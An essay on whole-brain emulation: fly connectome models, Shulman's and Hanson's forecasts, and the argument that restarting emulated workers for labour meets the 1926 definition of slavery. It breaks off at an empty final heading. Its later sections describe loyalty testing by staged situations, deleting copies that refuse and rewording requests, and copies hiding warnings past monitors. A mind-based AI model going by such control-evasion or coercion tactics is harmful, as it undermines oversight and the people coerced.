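# The enslavement of emulated people by saving, copying and restarting their minds for work

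## What an emulation is, and what saving, copying and restarting one means

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave, when run, as that brain's owner would have. Science fiction usually calls the idea uploading. The standard technical description, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), came out of an Oxford workshop. It sets out the machines and knowledge that emulating a brain would take, and the discoveries that would show it to be impossible. The workshop deliberately left out ethics and economics. Because an emulation is a file, whoever holds it can copy, run and delete it. When the file is a person, these everyday operations give the holder power over that person, and an employer would have obvious uses for that power.

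Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim about emulated people carries a silent "if someone could build one".

### Scan, model, run

In the version that Sandberg and Bostrom think is simplest, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice. The workshop's consensus was that the images must resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Imaging a whole human brain in such detail is a long way off. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human cortex that anyone has imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain.

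Software then turns the images into a model. It traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how strongly each responds to its inputs. The result is a database of parts and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that this is nearly enough to emulate a mind, and that nobody has to understand how the parts produce thought. If they are right, a company could run a mind without knowing how to read its thoughts.

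A brain model needs a body as well as a computer, because it sends signals to muscles and needs signals back from eyes and skin. The body can be a robot or a simulation in a virtual world. People deprived of sensation or movement in experiments show mental deficits within days, and an emulation presumably would too. Beyond the brain, body and world, a further layer of software allots computing power, collects diagnostics and makes backups. The person or firm in command of that layer is the controller.

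The word "emulation" makes a stronger claim than "simulation", and a little notation shows how. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I the input from its senses and O its behaviour. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries one state into the next and g the rule that turns states into behaviour. A simulation has to match O. An emulation must also share f, allowing for a relabelling of the states, so that it does the same things for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that someone trains on a person's diary. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out and it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Real brains are noisy, so nobody can ask for an exact match over time. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation stay within the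 range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

### Wiring and momentary state

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. In the notation above, it belongs roughly to f, though the line between f and x is not sharp because learning rewires the brain. The momentary state, x, includes which cells are firing, how much of each signalling chemical is present, and what the person is holding in mind.

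Long-term memory seems to survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity. In some operations surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation until this activity ceases, and the patient wakes with memories and personality largely intact. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, take this as evidence that stable structure carries long-term memory, while short-term recall more probably depends on passing states that current preservation methods would lose. They advocate brain preservation but concede a weakness on the second point. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expect an emulation not to remember the time just before the scan.

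Neuroscientists agree less about how much information the brain's structure holds. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But their median estimate of the chance that an emulation with the animal's long-term memories could be made from an ideally preserved brain was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from the living brain. The gap makes sense, because two synapses can look alike and behave differently. The survey's figures are a rough guide, since fewer than one in eight of the people invited replied and some of the researchers who ran it work on brain preservation.

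A copy of the accountant's wiring alone would preserve her knowledge of tax law and her habit of checking things twice, but not this morning's good mood or the instructions she heard five minutes ago. A copy of the state alone would be even less useful, because it would list the voltages of cells without recording how they connect. A controller who wants to hire her out rested, briefed and willing needs both.

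The scan probably cannot supply both the brain's wiring and its activity, but a running emulation can. Both are already in computer memory as numbers, and saving them means writing them to a file. So the valuable file would usually be one that the controller saved after the emulation had woken, settled in and slept well, rather than the scan.

### One worker, saved on a Monday

Suppose the accountant is already an emulation. She has slept and had a pleasant weekend, and the controller has just explained what kind of audits she will do this week. At nine on Monday morning the controller saves her. She notices nothing and goes on to answer her letters.

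At ten the controller starts two copies from the file. One audits a firm in Leeds and the other a firm in Lyon. Both remember the weekend, the briefing and the clock reading nine, and each believes, with equal reason, that she is the accountant. Neither remembers the letters. By noon the Leeds copy has found a fraud. The controller takes her report and deletes her. The report preserves her findings, but her memory of the morning is lost, and the Lyon copy knows nothing about the Leeds audit.

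On Thursday the controller restarts Monday's file. To the new copy, it seems to be nine o'clock on Monday, and she feels rested and freshly briefed. She has no memory of the letters, Leeds or Lyon. She will not learn that three days have passed unless someone shows her the correct date, and she cannot tell from memory whether this is the file's first run or its thousandth.

The controller could also have saved the Lyon copy at eleven, once she had learned the firm's books. That would have made a second file, and every copy started from it would remember an hour in Lyon. A copy remembers what happened on its own branch before its file was saved and what has happened since it was started, but nothing from any other branch.

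### What the controller can do that a slave owner could not

| The controller's power | What it does to an emulation | What the owner of a human slave had |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Produces a trained adult at a chosen moment, any number of times | Had to capture, buy or raise a person |
| Choosing inputs | Settles everything the copy sees, hears and feels | Could isolate people and keep them from reading, but they still had their own eyes and ears |
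| Setting speed | Fits a day of thought into an hour, or stretches it over a week | Could lengthen the working day, never change the pace of experience |
| Copying | Duplicates skill, memory and mood together | Had nothing like it; a slave's child was a new person |
| Stopping | Suspends all experience, with no gap that the copy can feel | Could lock people up, and they went on thinking |
| Deleting | Ends one copy and leaves the saved file | Could kill, and then had no worker |

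An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than people if computing power is scarce. They also argue that ordinary computer-generated random numbers could stand in for the brain's noise. If so, a controller could in principle make an emulation repeat the same hour, thought for thought, by supplying the same inputs and random numbers again.

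Deleting a copy and restarting the file it came from is probably the largest difference from historical slavery, because the restarted emulation remembers nothing that happened after the file was saved. Enslaved people remembered which overseer was cruel, which road led out and whom they could trust, and an owner had to reckon with what they might do about it. As Allain recounts in *Slavery Convention*, a slave rebellion led in 1804 to the revolution that turned the French colony of Saint-Domingue into the independent Republic of Haiti. A revolt of that kind takes people who can remember a grievance and a plan from one day to the next, which emulations restarted from the same file every morning cannot do.

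### The definition of 1926

The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain notes that a supplementary convention of 1956 and the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court use substantially the same definition. Under its wording, exercising one such power is enough, and "condition" suggests that a person can be a slave even if nobody has legal title to them.

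The owner of a thing may use it, keep what it earns, lend it, sell it or destroy it, and several of the controller's powers closely match these. A controller who runs the Leeds copy and keeps the fee is using her and profiting from her. Deleting her at will is destruction. Sending Monday's file to another firm for money is a sale, and the sender would also be a slave trader, because the treaty counts every act of trade or transport in slaves as slave trading. Starting and stopping her as the work requires looks like possession, because she has no say in when she exists.

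Control over an emulation's speed and inputs is harder to classify. A ship's captain decides much of what the crew see and hear for months without owning any of them, so these two powers seem to amount to slavery only when combined with others. Copying is unusual because owning something, such as a chair, has never meant being able to duplicate it. The nearest precedent is the owner's claim to the young of livestock, which slave law in the Americas extended to the children of enslaved women.

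Much also depends on what counts as "exercising" an owner's power under the 1926 treaty. A technician who pauses the accountant at her request uses the same switch as the controller but does not own her. A controller who could delete her at any moment decides whether she continues to live. But if that controller never deletes her or profits from her work, the controller may not be exercising an owner's power either, though the treaty's text does not settle the case.

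The 1956 convention lists debt bondage, which might look like ordinary employment, as a practice similar to slavery. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges labour against a debt, and either the value of the work does not go towards paying it off or the length and nature of the work are not fixed. An emulation who must work off the price of her own scan, with no set end date, would be in that position.

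### Whether anyone is there, and who

All this assumes that a running copy has a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could reproduce everything a person does and still lack one. Searle compared this to a computer model of a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. An emulation, however, by definition duplicates a brain's internal computational structure and not merely its outputs, and Chalmers (2010) holds in *The Singularity* that any system that does this will also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind.

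In the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work, and her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded gradually, she would sincerely report vivid colours she no longer saw. If it stopped all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Both seem less likely than her experience continuing. A critic can reply that consciousness might depend on something in living tissue other than its signals. Interviewing an emulation would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who believed she was conscious would say she was either way.

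Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observes that emulations could replace human workers in almost any mental task whether or not they have mental states. Firms would therefore have the same reason to run them either way, and would not need to know first whether they are conscious. The arguments about slavery assume only that an emulation could be conscious, not that it would be.

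They also need to explain how the accountant is related to her copies. The relation cannot be identity, because if the Leeds copy and the Lyon copy were both the person the controller saved at nine, they would be the same person as each other, and they are in different cities thinking different things. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, rather than identity. Shulman quotes R as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. *What Matters in Survival*, a chapter on Parfit, brings out the feature of R that matters for copying, which is that it can branch, unlike identity.

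In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third thought a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. But if Parfit is right, the accountant at nine on Monday has as much reason to dread a copy's bad morning in Leeds as a bad afternoon of her own.

A controller could also appeal to Parfit's view. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) explains that Parfit thought his view should lead us to deny the moral importance of the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. A controller could then say that the Leeds copy suffers so that the Thursday copy may prosper, much as anyone gives up an evening to have a free weekend. The comparison fails by Parfit's own reasoning, because the person who gives up the evening is connected to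 the person who enjoys the weekend and remembers the sacrifice. The Leeds and Thursday copies share a past up to nine o'clock on Monday, but after that no memory or intention passes between them.

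## The fruit fly brain that anyone can copy and run

Programmers already download maps of a fruit fly's brain, load them into a simulator, run them, stop them, and restart them from the same starting point, much as a controller would do with the accountant's file. These simulations are still far from being emulations, though.

### From map to running model

A project led from Princeton used electron-microscope images to assemble FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned it into a working model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections.

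They used one of the simplest model neurons available, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It has a voltage, v, that sits at −52 millivolts when nothing is happening. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and the effect of each push leaks away. If v reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Between spikes,

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ,

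where V is the resting voltage and g is the input that has recently arrived. T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage drifts back to rest, and τ (5 milliseconds) how fast the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. The jump is positive if the upstream neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them, which software had guessed from the images. By these equations, a resting neuron needs a simultaneous volley through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire, or fewer if the volleys keep coming.

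The synapse counts come from the map, and nearly all the other values come from earlier measurements on flies. The team tuned only the 0.275, choosing it so that a strong taste of sugar would drive a neuron that controls a feeding muscle to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They did not train the model on any task.

All the neurons in the model stay silent until an experimenter stimulates some of them. For each experiment, the team simulated one second of activity 30 times, starting from silence each time. Each simulated second took about five minutes to run on one processor thread.

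### What the 91% measures

A hungry fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing cells, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's real wiring.

They also tested the model against living flies engineered so that light switches on chosen neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the proboscis extend. Ten of those did, as did four of the other 95. More impressively, the model predicted that a group of taste cells that earlier work had linked to attraction would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not stop it on strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way.

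Across 164 predictions of this kind, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106 cell types, the figure falls to 84%, because most of those cells have nothing to do with the proboscis. Answering "no" for all 106 would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%.

Press accounts overstated these results. RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) gave 91% as the "behavioral accuracy" of a later virtual fly with a body. A company announcement that Human Progress reposted credited the 2024 model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy, and Futurism repeated the claim. The 95% may come from the light experiment, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. Both numbers measure how often the model correctly predicted which cells take part in feeding and in one kind of grooming, not how much of a fly's behaviour it reproduces.

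The model missed a cell type that probably works by releasing neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. It also represents inhibition poorly, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. Its results also depend on a guess that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons. When the team assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

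### A body that already knew how to walk

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect following taste cues towards slices of banana, stopping to groom off virtual dust, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work much more modestly, as mostly an integration of published parts. It gives no accuracy figure. It gives the brain model's size as about 140,000 neurons, the size of a fuller FlyWire catalogue, compared with 127,400 in the 2024 paper.

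Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's software converts events in the virtual world into firing in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads a few output neurons and moves the body. Most of these output neurons are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon reads only two for steering, one for forward speed and a few others for actions such as grooming. It uses MN9 for feeding. These signals go to controllers already trained to move a body with 87 joints the way a fly does. Eon compares the signals to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Its engineers set by hand how strongly a given firing rate turns the fly. Eon concedes that the vision in the video is somewhat "decorative", because what the fly sees barely affects what it does.

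Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the connectome in this arrangement acts only as a switch. The body software supplies the gait and balance, and could produce fly-like movement even from random signals. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes similar doubts from Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, who points out that Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to compare its fly with a random network.

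In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a virtual fly body to the connectome of a nematode worm. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the body walked like a fly. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the right brain is controlling the body. The experiment does not show that Eon's connectome contributed nothing, though. The worm's signals passed through a network trained to turn them into leg movements, whereas Eon describes hand-set links to controllers that were already trained (The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning). The 2024 shuffling test also suggests that the proboscis response to sugar depends on the connectome's wiring. The connectome is probably what makes Eon's fly eat, while the walking probably comes from its body software.

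"Upload" also implies that a particular fly went into the computer, and it's hard to say which one. The central wiring comes from the FlyWire female, and the body comes from an X-ray scan. The visual system is a network that researchers trained on a task, using a template they built from many repeats of the same circuit. The Carboncopies Foundation calls anything without an individual's own memories or synaptic strengths a generic model. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

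### The male fly plays Doom

FlyWire maps only the fly's brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, with 166,691 neurons in total. The journal *Cell* published the work on 3 September 2026, and Google, a partner in the project, announced it the same day. Checking the map by hand took 44 person-years, according to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, a report on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru.

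Three days later, a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, had connected the map to the shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), software turns the brightness of each frame into stimulation for 3,335 visual neurons and its colour into stimulation for 811. Activity then spreads through the simulated network, and more software converts the response into turning, walking and shooting.

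In the middle step, the connectome determines which neurons a signal reaches, and Wormuth supplied the rest. Flies have no neuron for firing a shotgun, and IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out that the developers decided which cells would trigger which commands. The learning mechanism is also an addition. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells and adjusts nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the model that corresponds to the fly's memory centre. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence of learning, and that an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. After thousands of rounds, the player still could not survive.

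Other developers soon followed. Jessica Paquette used the same map to control Mario in Super Mario 64, where he jumps about and runs into a wall. She had GPT Astra, an AI model, write the code, "just for fun". Others put the fly into Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, thinks such demonstrations show that the map is useful because they turn arbitrary input into "functional decisions". That is too generous, since Mario runs into a wall, and no one seems to have checked whether a scrambled map would play any worse.

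PlayGround.ru calls the damage signal a punishment, but the word describes the signal's purpose and doesn't show that anything in the program is being hurt. Trym Braathen, posting on an effective altruism forum about Eon's fly, first supposed that a fully copied brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain, but became much less confident after reading how Eon had built it. His doubt seems justified. Chalmers's argument for conscious emulations does not apply to these models, because they leave out much of a brain's internal structure. Nobody knows which features of a fly's brain would matter for feeling, so the omissions don't prove that the models feel nothing, but there is no evidence here that a fly model suffers.

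### What a saved fly would need

The accountant's file on Monday held her mood and her instructions as well as her wiring. The fly maps come from dead tissue and don't record which neurons were firing when the animal died, whether it was hungry, or what it had just smelled. The fly model usually starts with no neurons firing, which doesn't match any moment in a fly's life. A programmer could save the Doom model halfway through a round, including its voltages, and restart it from there, but that would restore an earlier state of the program rather than of a fly.

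Recording the missing activity is hard even in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempt covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, and recordings on that scale are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers very rarely have both an activity recording and a wiring map from the same animal.

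Even a perfect recording of a brain at one instant would not be enough to emulate it without the rules by which it changes. The 2024 model cannot learn. It also gives every synapse the same strength, so it loses anything the fly had learned by changing the strength of synapses rather than adding or removing them. The model also leaves out hormones and neuropeptides, so it responds to sugar in the same way whether the original fly was starving or full.

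### The distance to a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues give figures for mammals, as they stood in September 2025:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Largest piece mapped down to the synapse | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |
| Checking by hand | A small fraction of about 120,000 neurons | 104 neurons out of about 16,000 |
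| Storage for images of the whole brain | About 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) |
| Neurons recorded at once | About 1 million, roughly 1% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

Projects under way in 2025 aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of it. The results of 2026 have mostly made the fly map more complete. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes another map, besides the male one, that adds the connections between the nervous system and the rest of the body. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who worked on the new map, says earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat".

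Computing power is the smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would require about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion operations a second), which a single top-end graphics chip can deliver, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, about a thousand times as much. Research groups have run networks approaching human size on large clusters, but with greatly simplified neurons and without a human's wiring.

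Measuring the wiring is much further off. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish reconstructions. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's. A wiring map would still not show the neurons' activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in mammals to cover only part of the brain for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then applying that to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that this can be done.

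### Uses the makers did not choose

Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* reports that Google hoped the male fly's map would help scientists learn how nervous systems "perceive the world, react to stimuli", and how damaged pathways might one day be repaired. Janelia, which led the project, released the data under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, so people who wanted to connect it to Doom didn't need to ask permission.

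Copying and running the fly brain didn't take much expertise either. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how a blogger called chemicalmind tried to rebuild the virtual fly from publicly available parts after Eon's announcement. The blogger was not a neuroscientist and hated the programming language involved. The blogger had hoped that the taste of sugar alone would make the fly walk forward, but it didn't.

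The files that result from this expensive work are also small. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that one Minecraft add-on carries its version of the wiring in about 23 megabytes, after dropping the weakest connections. Anyone who installs the add-on has a copy, and those copies would keep running even if Janelia regretted the licence and took down its download page. A human scan released on the same terms would be just as hard to recall, which is the predicament of the scanned man in the short story "Lena".

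## Shulman's worker, restarted from its best moment for every task

Restarting the fly model doesn't improve its performance, because the model never gets tired or bored. A human emulation would get tired or bored, but in his 2010 paper Shulman describes how a controller could prevent this by never letting a copy run long enough to tire, and how the same method could keep a copy loyal.

### Saving, choosing and restarting

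The controller saves the worker's state at regular intervals and identifies when she was most productive. For each short task, the controller starts a new copy from the file saved at that moment and deletes the copy when she finishes. Shulman thinks the gap between a worker's best and average performance could be very large. He cites research on lost sleep, rest breaks and medical errors after long shifts, and adds that people do no work while asleep.

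Frequent saving would probably be affordable. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could save archive copies at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), or at least 288 times per subjective day.

Shulman doesn't explain how the controller would find the best saved file. It could start ten copies from each file, give them all the same hour-long audit and compare the results. That takes 2,880 copies, which a firm with a thousand machines could run in three hours. The top score would partly reflect luck, so the firm should test the leading files again. It might also keep several, since the accountant may be best at checking figures in one state and at calming a client in another.

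Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply output "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour, "at the cost of the deletion of enormous numbers of short-lived emulations". He doesn't show how he reached the estimate, but a rough calculation makes it believable.

### An invented example

The figures here are invented. Suppose the accountant, left to live normally, works 10 hours in every 24 at an average of 70% of her peak productivity, the equivalent of 7 peak hours a day. Now suppose the controller restarts her every hour from her best moment, and she averages 95% over that hour. No machine time goes to rest, so the machine yields 24 × 0.95 = 22.8 peak hours a day, about 3.3 times as much.

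More generally, let h be the hours an ordinary emulation works in 24 and p her average productivity as a fraction of her peak. Let a restarted copy work for a time L at a fraction q of the peak, and let each new copy take a time c to load. Then

gain = (24/h) × (q/p) × L/(L + c).

With no loading time, the gain in the example is 2.4 × 1.36 × 1, or about 3.3. If loading takes five minutes, the last factor falls to 60/65 and the gain falls to about 3.

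| Arrangement | Peak hours a day | Gain | Deletions a day, per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal life, with rest and sleep | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Restart after each 10-hour working day | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Restart every hour | 22.8 | 3.3 | 24 |
| Restart every hour, five minutes to load | 21 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from skipping rest, which the controller can do with far fewer deletions. Running the accountant through an ordinary ten-hour day and deleting her at bedtime multiplies output by 2.4. Switching to hourly restarts adds another 36% but deletes ten times as many copies. A controller who saw no downside to deletion would take the 36%. If engineers enabled emulations to work round the clock without sleep or any decline in performance, restarting would add only that 36%.

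Hanson gives a similar figure in *The Age of Em*. He expects copies that last no longer than a working day to save "a factor of two or three in costs", and he thinks many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. Nobody can check either estimate against a real emulation, but the arithmetic relies only on the fact that people sleep and get tired.

### Jobs that take longer than an hour

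A fresh copy knows nothing about her task. If she has to read a briefing first, that uses up part of her hour. In the invented example, if the briefing takes more than about 17 minutes, restarting every hour produces less work than running one copy for ten hours and briefing her once.

Shulman's answer is to save a new state after the worker has learned what the job requires, and to start copies from that file for the separate parts of the job. Say the accountant needs six hours to learn a large firm's books. The file would preserve her tiredness as well as her knowledge, so the controller lets her sleep for eight hours before saving. A hundred copies then do an hour's work each. Including the learning and the sleep, the job takes 114 hours of machine time, compared with about 340 for an accountant living normally. If the job had only ten parts, it would take 24 hours instead of 47. The more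 often a controller reuses what one copy has learned, the closer the gain gets to its maximum.

The hundred copies could also run at once on a hundred machines and finish within an hour. But this works only for jobs that split into independent pieces. If the fortieth copy needs to know what the first thirty-nine discovered, somebody has to write it down for her to read, and the briefings get longer as the job goes on. The procedure would suit checking a hundred branches of a bank, but probably not following one suspicious payment through a hundred accounts.

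### Training by trial and deletion

Shulman regards the gain from fresh workers as a one-off and expects larger gains from using the same power to improve them. A controller could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all and delete all but the best. Each new generation would be built from the best of the last, so the improvements would accumulate.

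The controller could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, with an occasional improvement, and says the work would be feasible only if researchers could delete the failures. This seems worse for the copies than the hourly audits. The accountant's copy at least has a tolerable hour checking invoices before ending, whereas researchers would run these experiments expecting most copies to wake with damaged minds.

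### Keeping a copy loyal

A restart also undoes any change in a worker's motives or loyalties. Every copy from one file starts with the same ones, so the controller can study some copies to learn about the rest. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Direct observation would be the weakest of these methods if firms still couldn't read an emulation's thoughts. Once a file has passed, the controller replaces each copy after a short period of work, before experience can change her values.

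Testing cannot guarantee loyalty. If 1,000 test copies all behave loyally, the controller can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would do otherwise in the same conditions. A firm with a thousand machines and hourly restarts runs 24,000 copies a day, so as many as 72 of them could still rebel. Each copy would have at most an hour to do harm, and would have to wonder whether her chance to rebel was another staged test. Hanson expects emulations to suspect a test when their situation is unusual, and so to be especially loyal then.

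Replacing the worker with a restarted copy for every task removes most of the ways people come to resist an employer. If one copy of the accountant notices from the dates on some invoices that her "Monday" was weeks ago, later copies won't know what she discovered, and the controller can remove the dates from the next batch. If another copy refuses to approve a dishonest set of accounts, the controller deletes her, rewords the request and tries again. Because each new copy remembers none of the earlier attempts, she can't learn to recognise the persuasion as the controller gets better at it.

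Organising is harder still. Two copies who run at the same time could agree on a plan, but neither will exist long enough to carry it far. They could try to hide a warning for later copies in their work. In his discussion of arms treaties, Shulman suggests that teams of monitors should send only short, public messages so that they can't use codes. An employer could impose the same rule on audit reports.

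Each copy keeps only what the worker thought and decided before the save. If the accountant had decided on Sunday night never to work for a firm that deletes people, every copy made from Monday's file would start with that decision. A controller who discovered this would go back to a file from before Sunday or hire someone else.

Shulman is mostly interested in how governments might use dependable copies. A state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police from one vetted file, with perhaps one such copy for every other resident. He thinks it could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Rival states could also admit each other's inspectors, if the inspectors were regularly reset to an earlier save and so took no secrets home. Such inspections are attractive, and they rely on the same erasure of memory that makes the accountant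 so easy to control.

### The worker who accepts deletion

Shulman assumes that the workers do not mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as a bee dies defending the hive. He says much of the extra productivity comes from being able to copy and delete emulations "without objections from the individual emulations being deleted".

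Shulman suggests several reasons why a person might not object to being deleted and restarted. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might think of deletion, followed by a restart from last night's file, as no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. The procedure works as long as the worker believes this, whether or not the belief is right. Someone else might think deletion is death but accept it for a cause. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects.

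An emulation might also want to make her successors less selfish than she is. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C, whom she cares about equally. If each copy looks after only itself, it may harm the other, and A would count harm to either as a loss to herself. So A has a selfish reason to have B and C trained, before they part, to care about each other.

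If anyone can copy a skilled worker, Shulman expects competing firms to keep adding copies until her wage falls to the cost of the hardware she runs on. A small advantage in productivity then determines which workers can pay for their hardware. In the invented example, if a machine's daily rent rises to the value of 20 peak hours of work, the accountant who restarts every hour can pay it because she produces 22.8, while the one who insists on sleeping produces 7 and can't. Superorganisms might also have an advantage in selling improved minds. Any buyer of an improved emulation would be tempted to pirate her, but the members of a superorganism could agree among themselves not to flood the market with copies, without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

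Shulman doubts that a national ban on these practices would last. He thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every three weeks while its stricter neighbour doubled every four, the first would be about twenty times as large as the second after a year. War would add to the pressure on a ban. Shulman describes a state that could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That prospect would appal people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism could replace the 90% from saved files. He concludes that only some form of world government could keep superorganisms from becoming dominant.

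### The worker who does not

Shulman's only comment on workers who want to go on living is that self-concerned individuals "would prefer to escape". He doesn't discuss what happens if they can't. Running the procedure on such a person would be slavery by the 1926 definition.

The procedure doesn't require the worker's consent, only an hour of good work, which she may give as readily if she doesn't know she is about to end as if she doesn't mind. The accountant saved at nine on Monday expects to finish the audit and go home. If she stays ignorant, the controller gets the full 22.8 peak hours from her. Under the competitive pressure Shulman describes, a controller gains as much by deceiving her as by finding someone devoted.

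It might be hard to keep the emulation ignorant, though. In a society where firms restarted people every hour, everyone would know about it, and she might wake at her desk and immediately ask for proof of the date. The controller could use a file saved before the practice became common, but then her knowledge of tax law would become increasingly outdated.

A controller who couldn't deceive her could bribe or threaten her. The controller could promise a long retirement in return for an hour's work, break the promise, and make it again to the next copy, who wouldn't know it had been broken. The controller could reuse threats in the same way. Punishing one copy would teach the next one nothing, but the controller could try a hundred different threats and keep the one that produced the most work.

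Frightened people may work badly, but even if coercion cut the accountant's output to 60% of her peak, the machine would still yield the equivalent of 14.4 peak hours a day, twice what it would yield if she were free to rest. So at the same level of skill, enslaved workers could drive free workers who refuse deletion out of the market, and workers who willingly accept deletion could drive out the enslaved. An employer would have a lasting reason to use force only if no willing worker was as good at the job, or if guarding and deceiving people cost less than finding and training volunteers. Shulman's argument from competition is therefore some reason to expect less open coercion in the long run, but competition would give very little protection to people with rare skills, and the first people scanned might well be among them.

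### Hanson's objections

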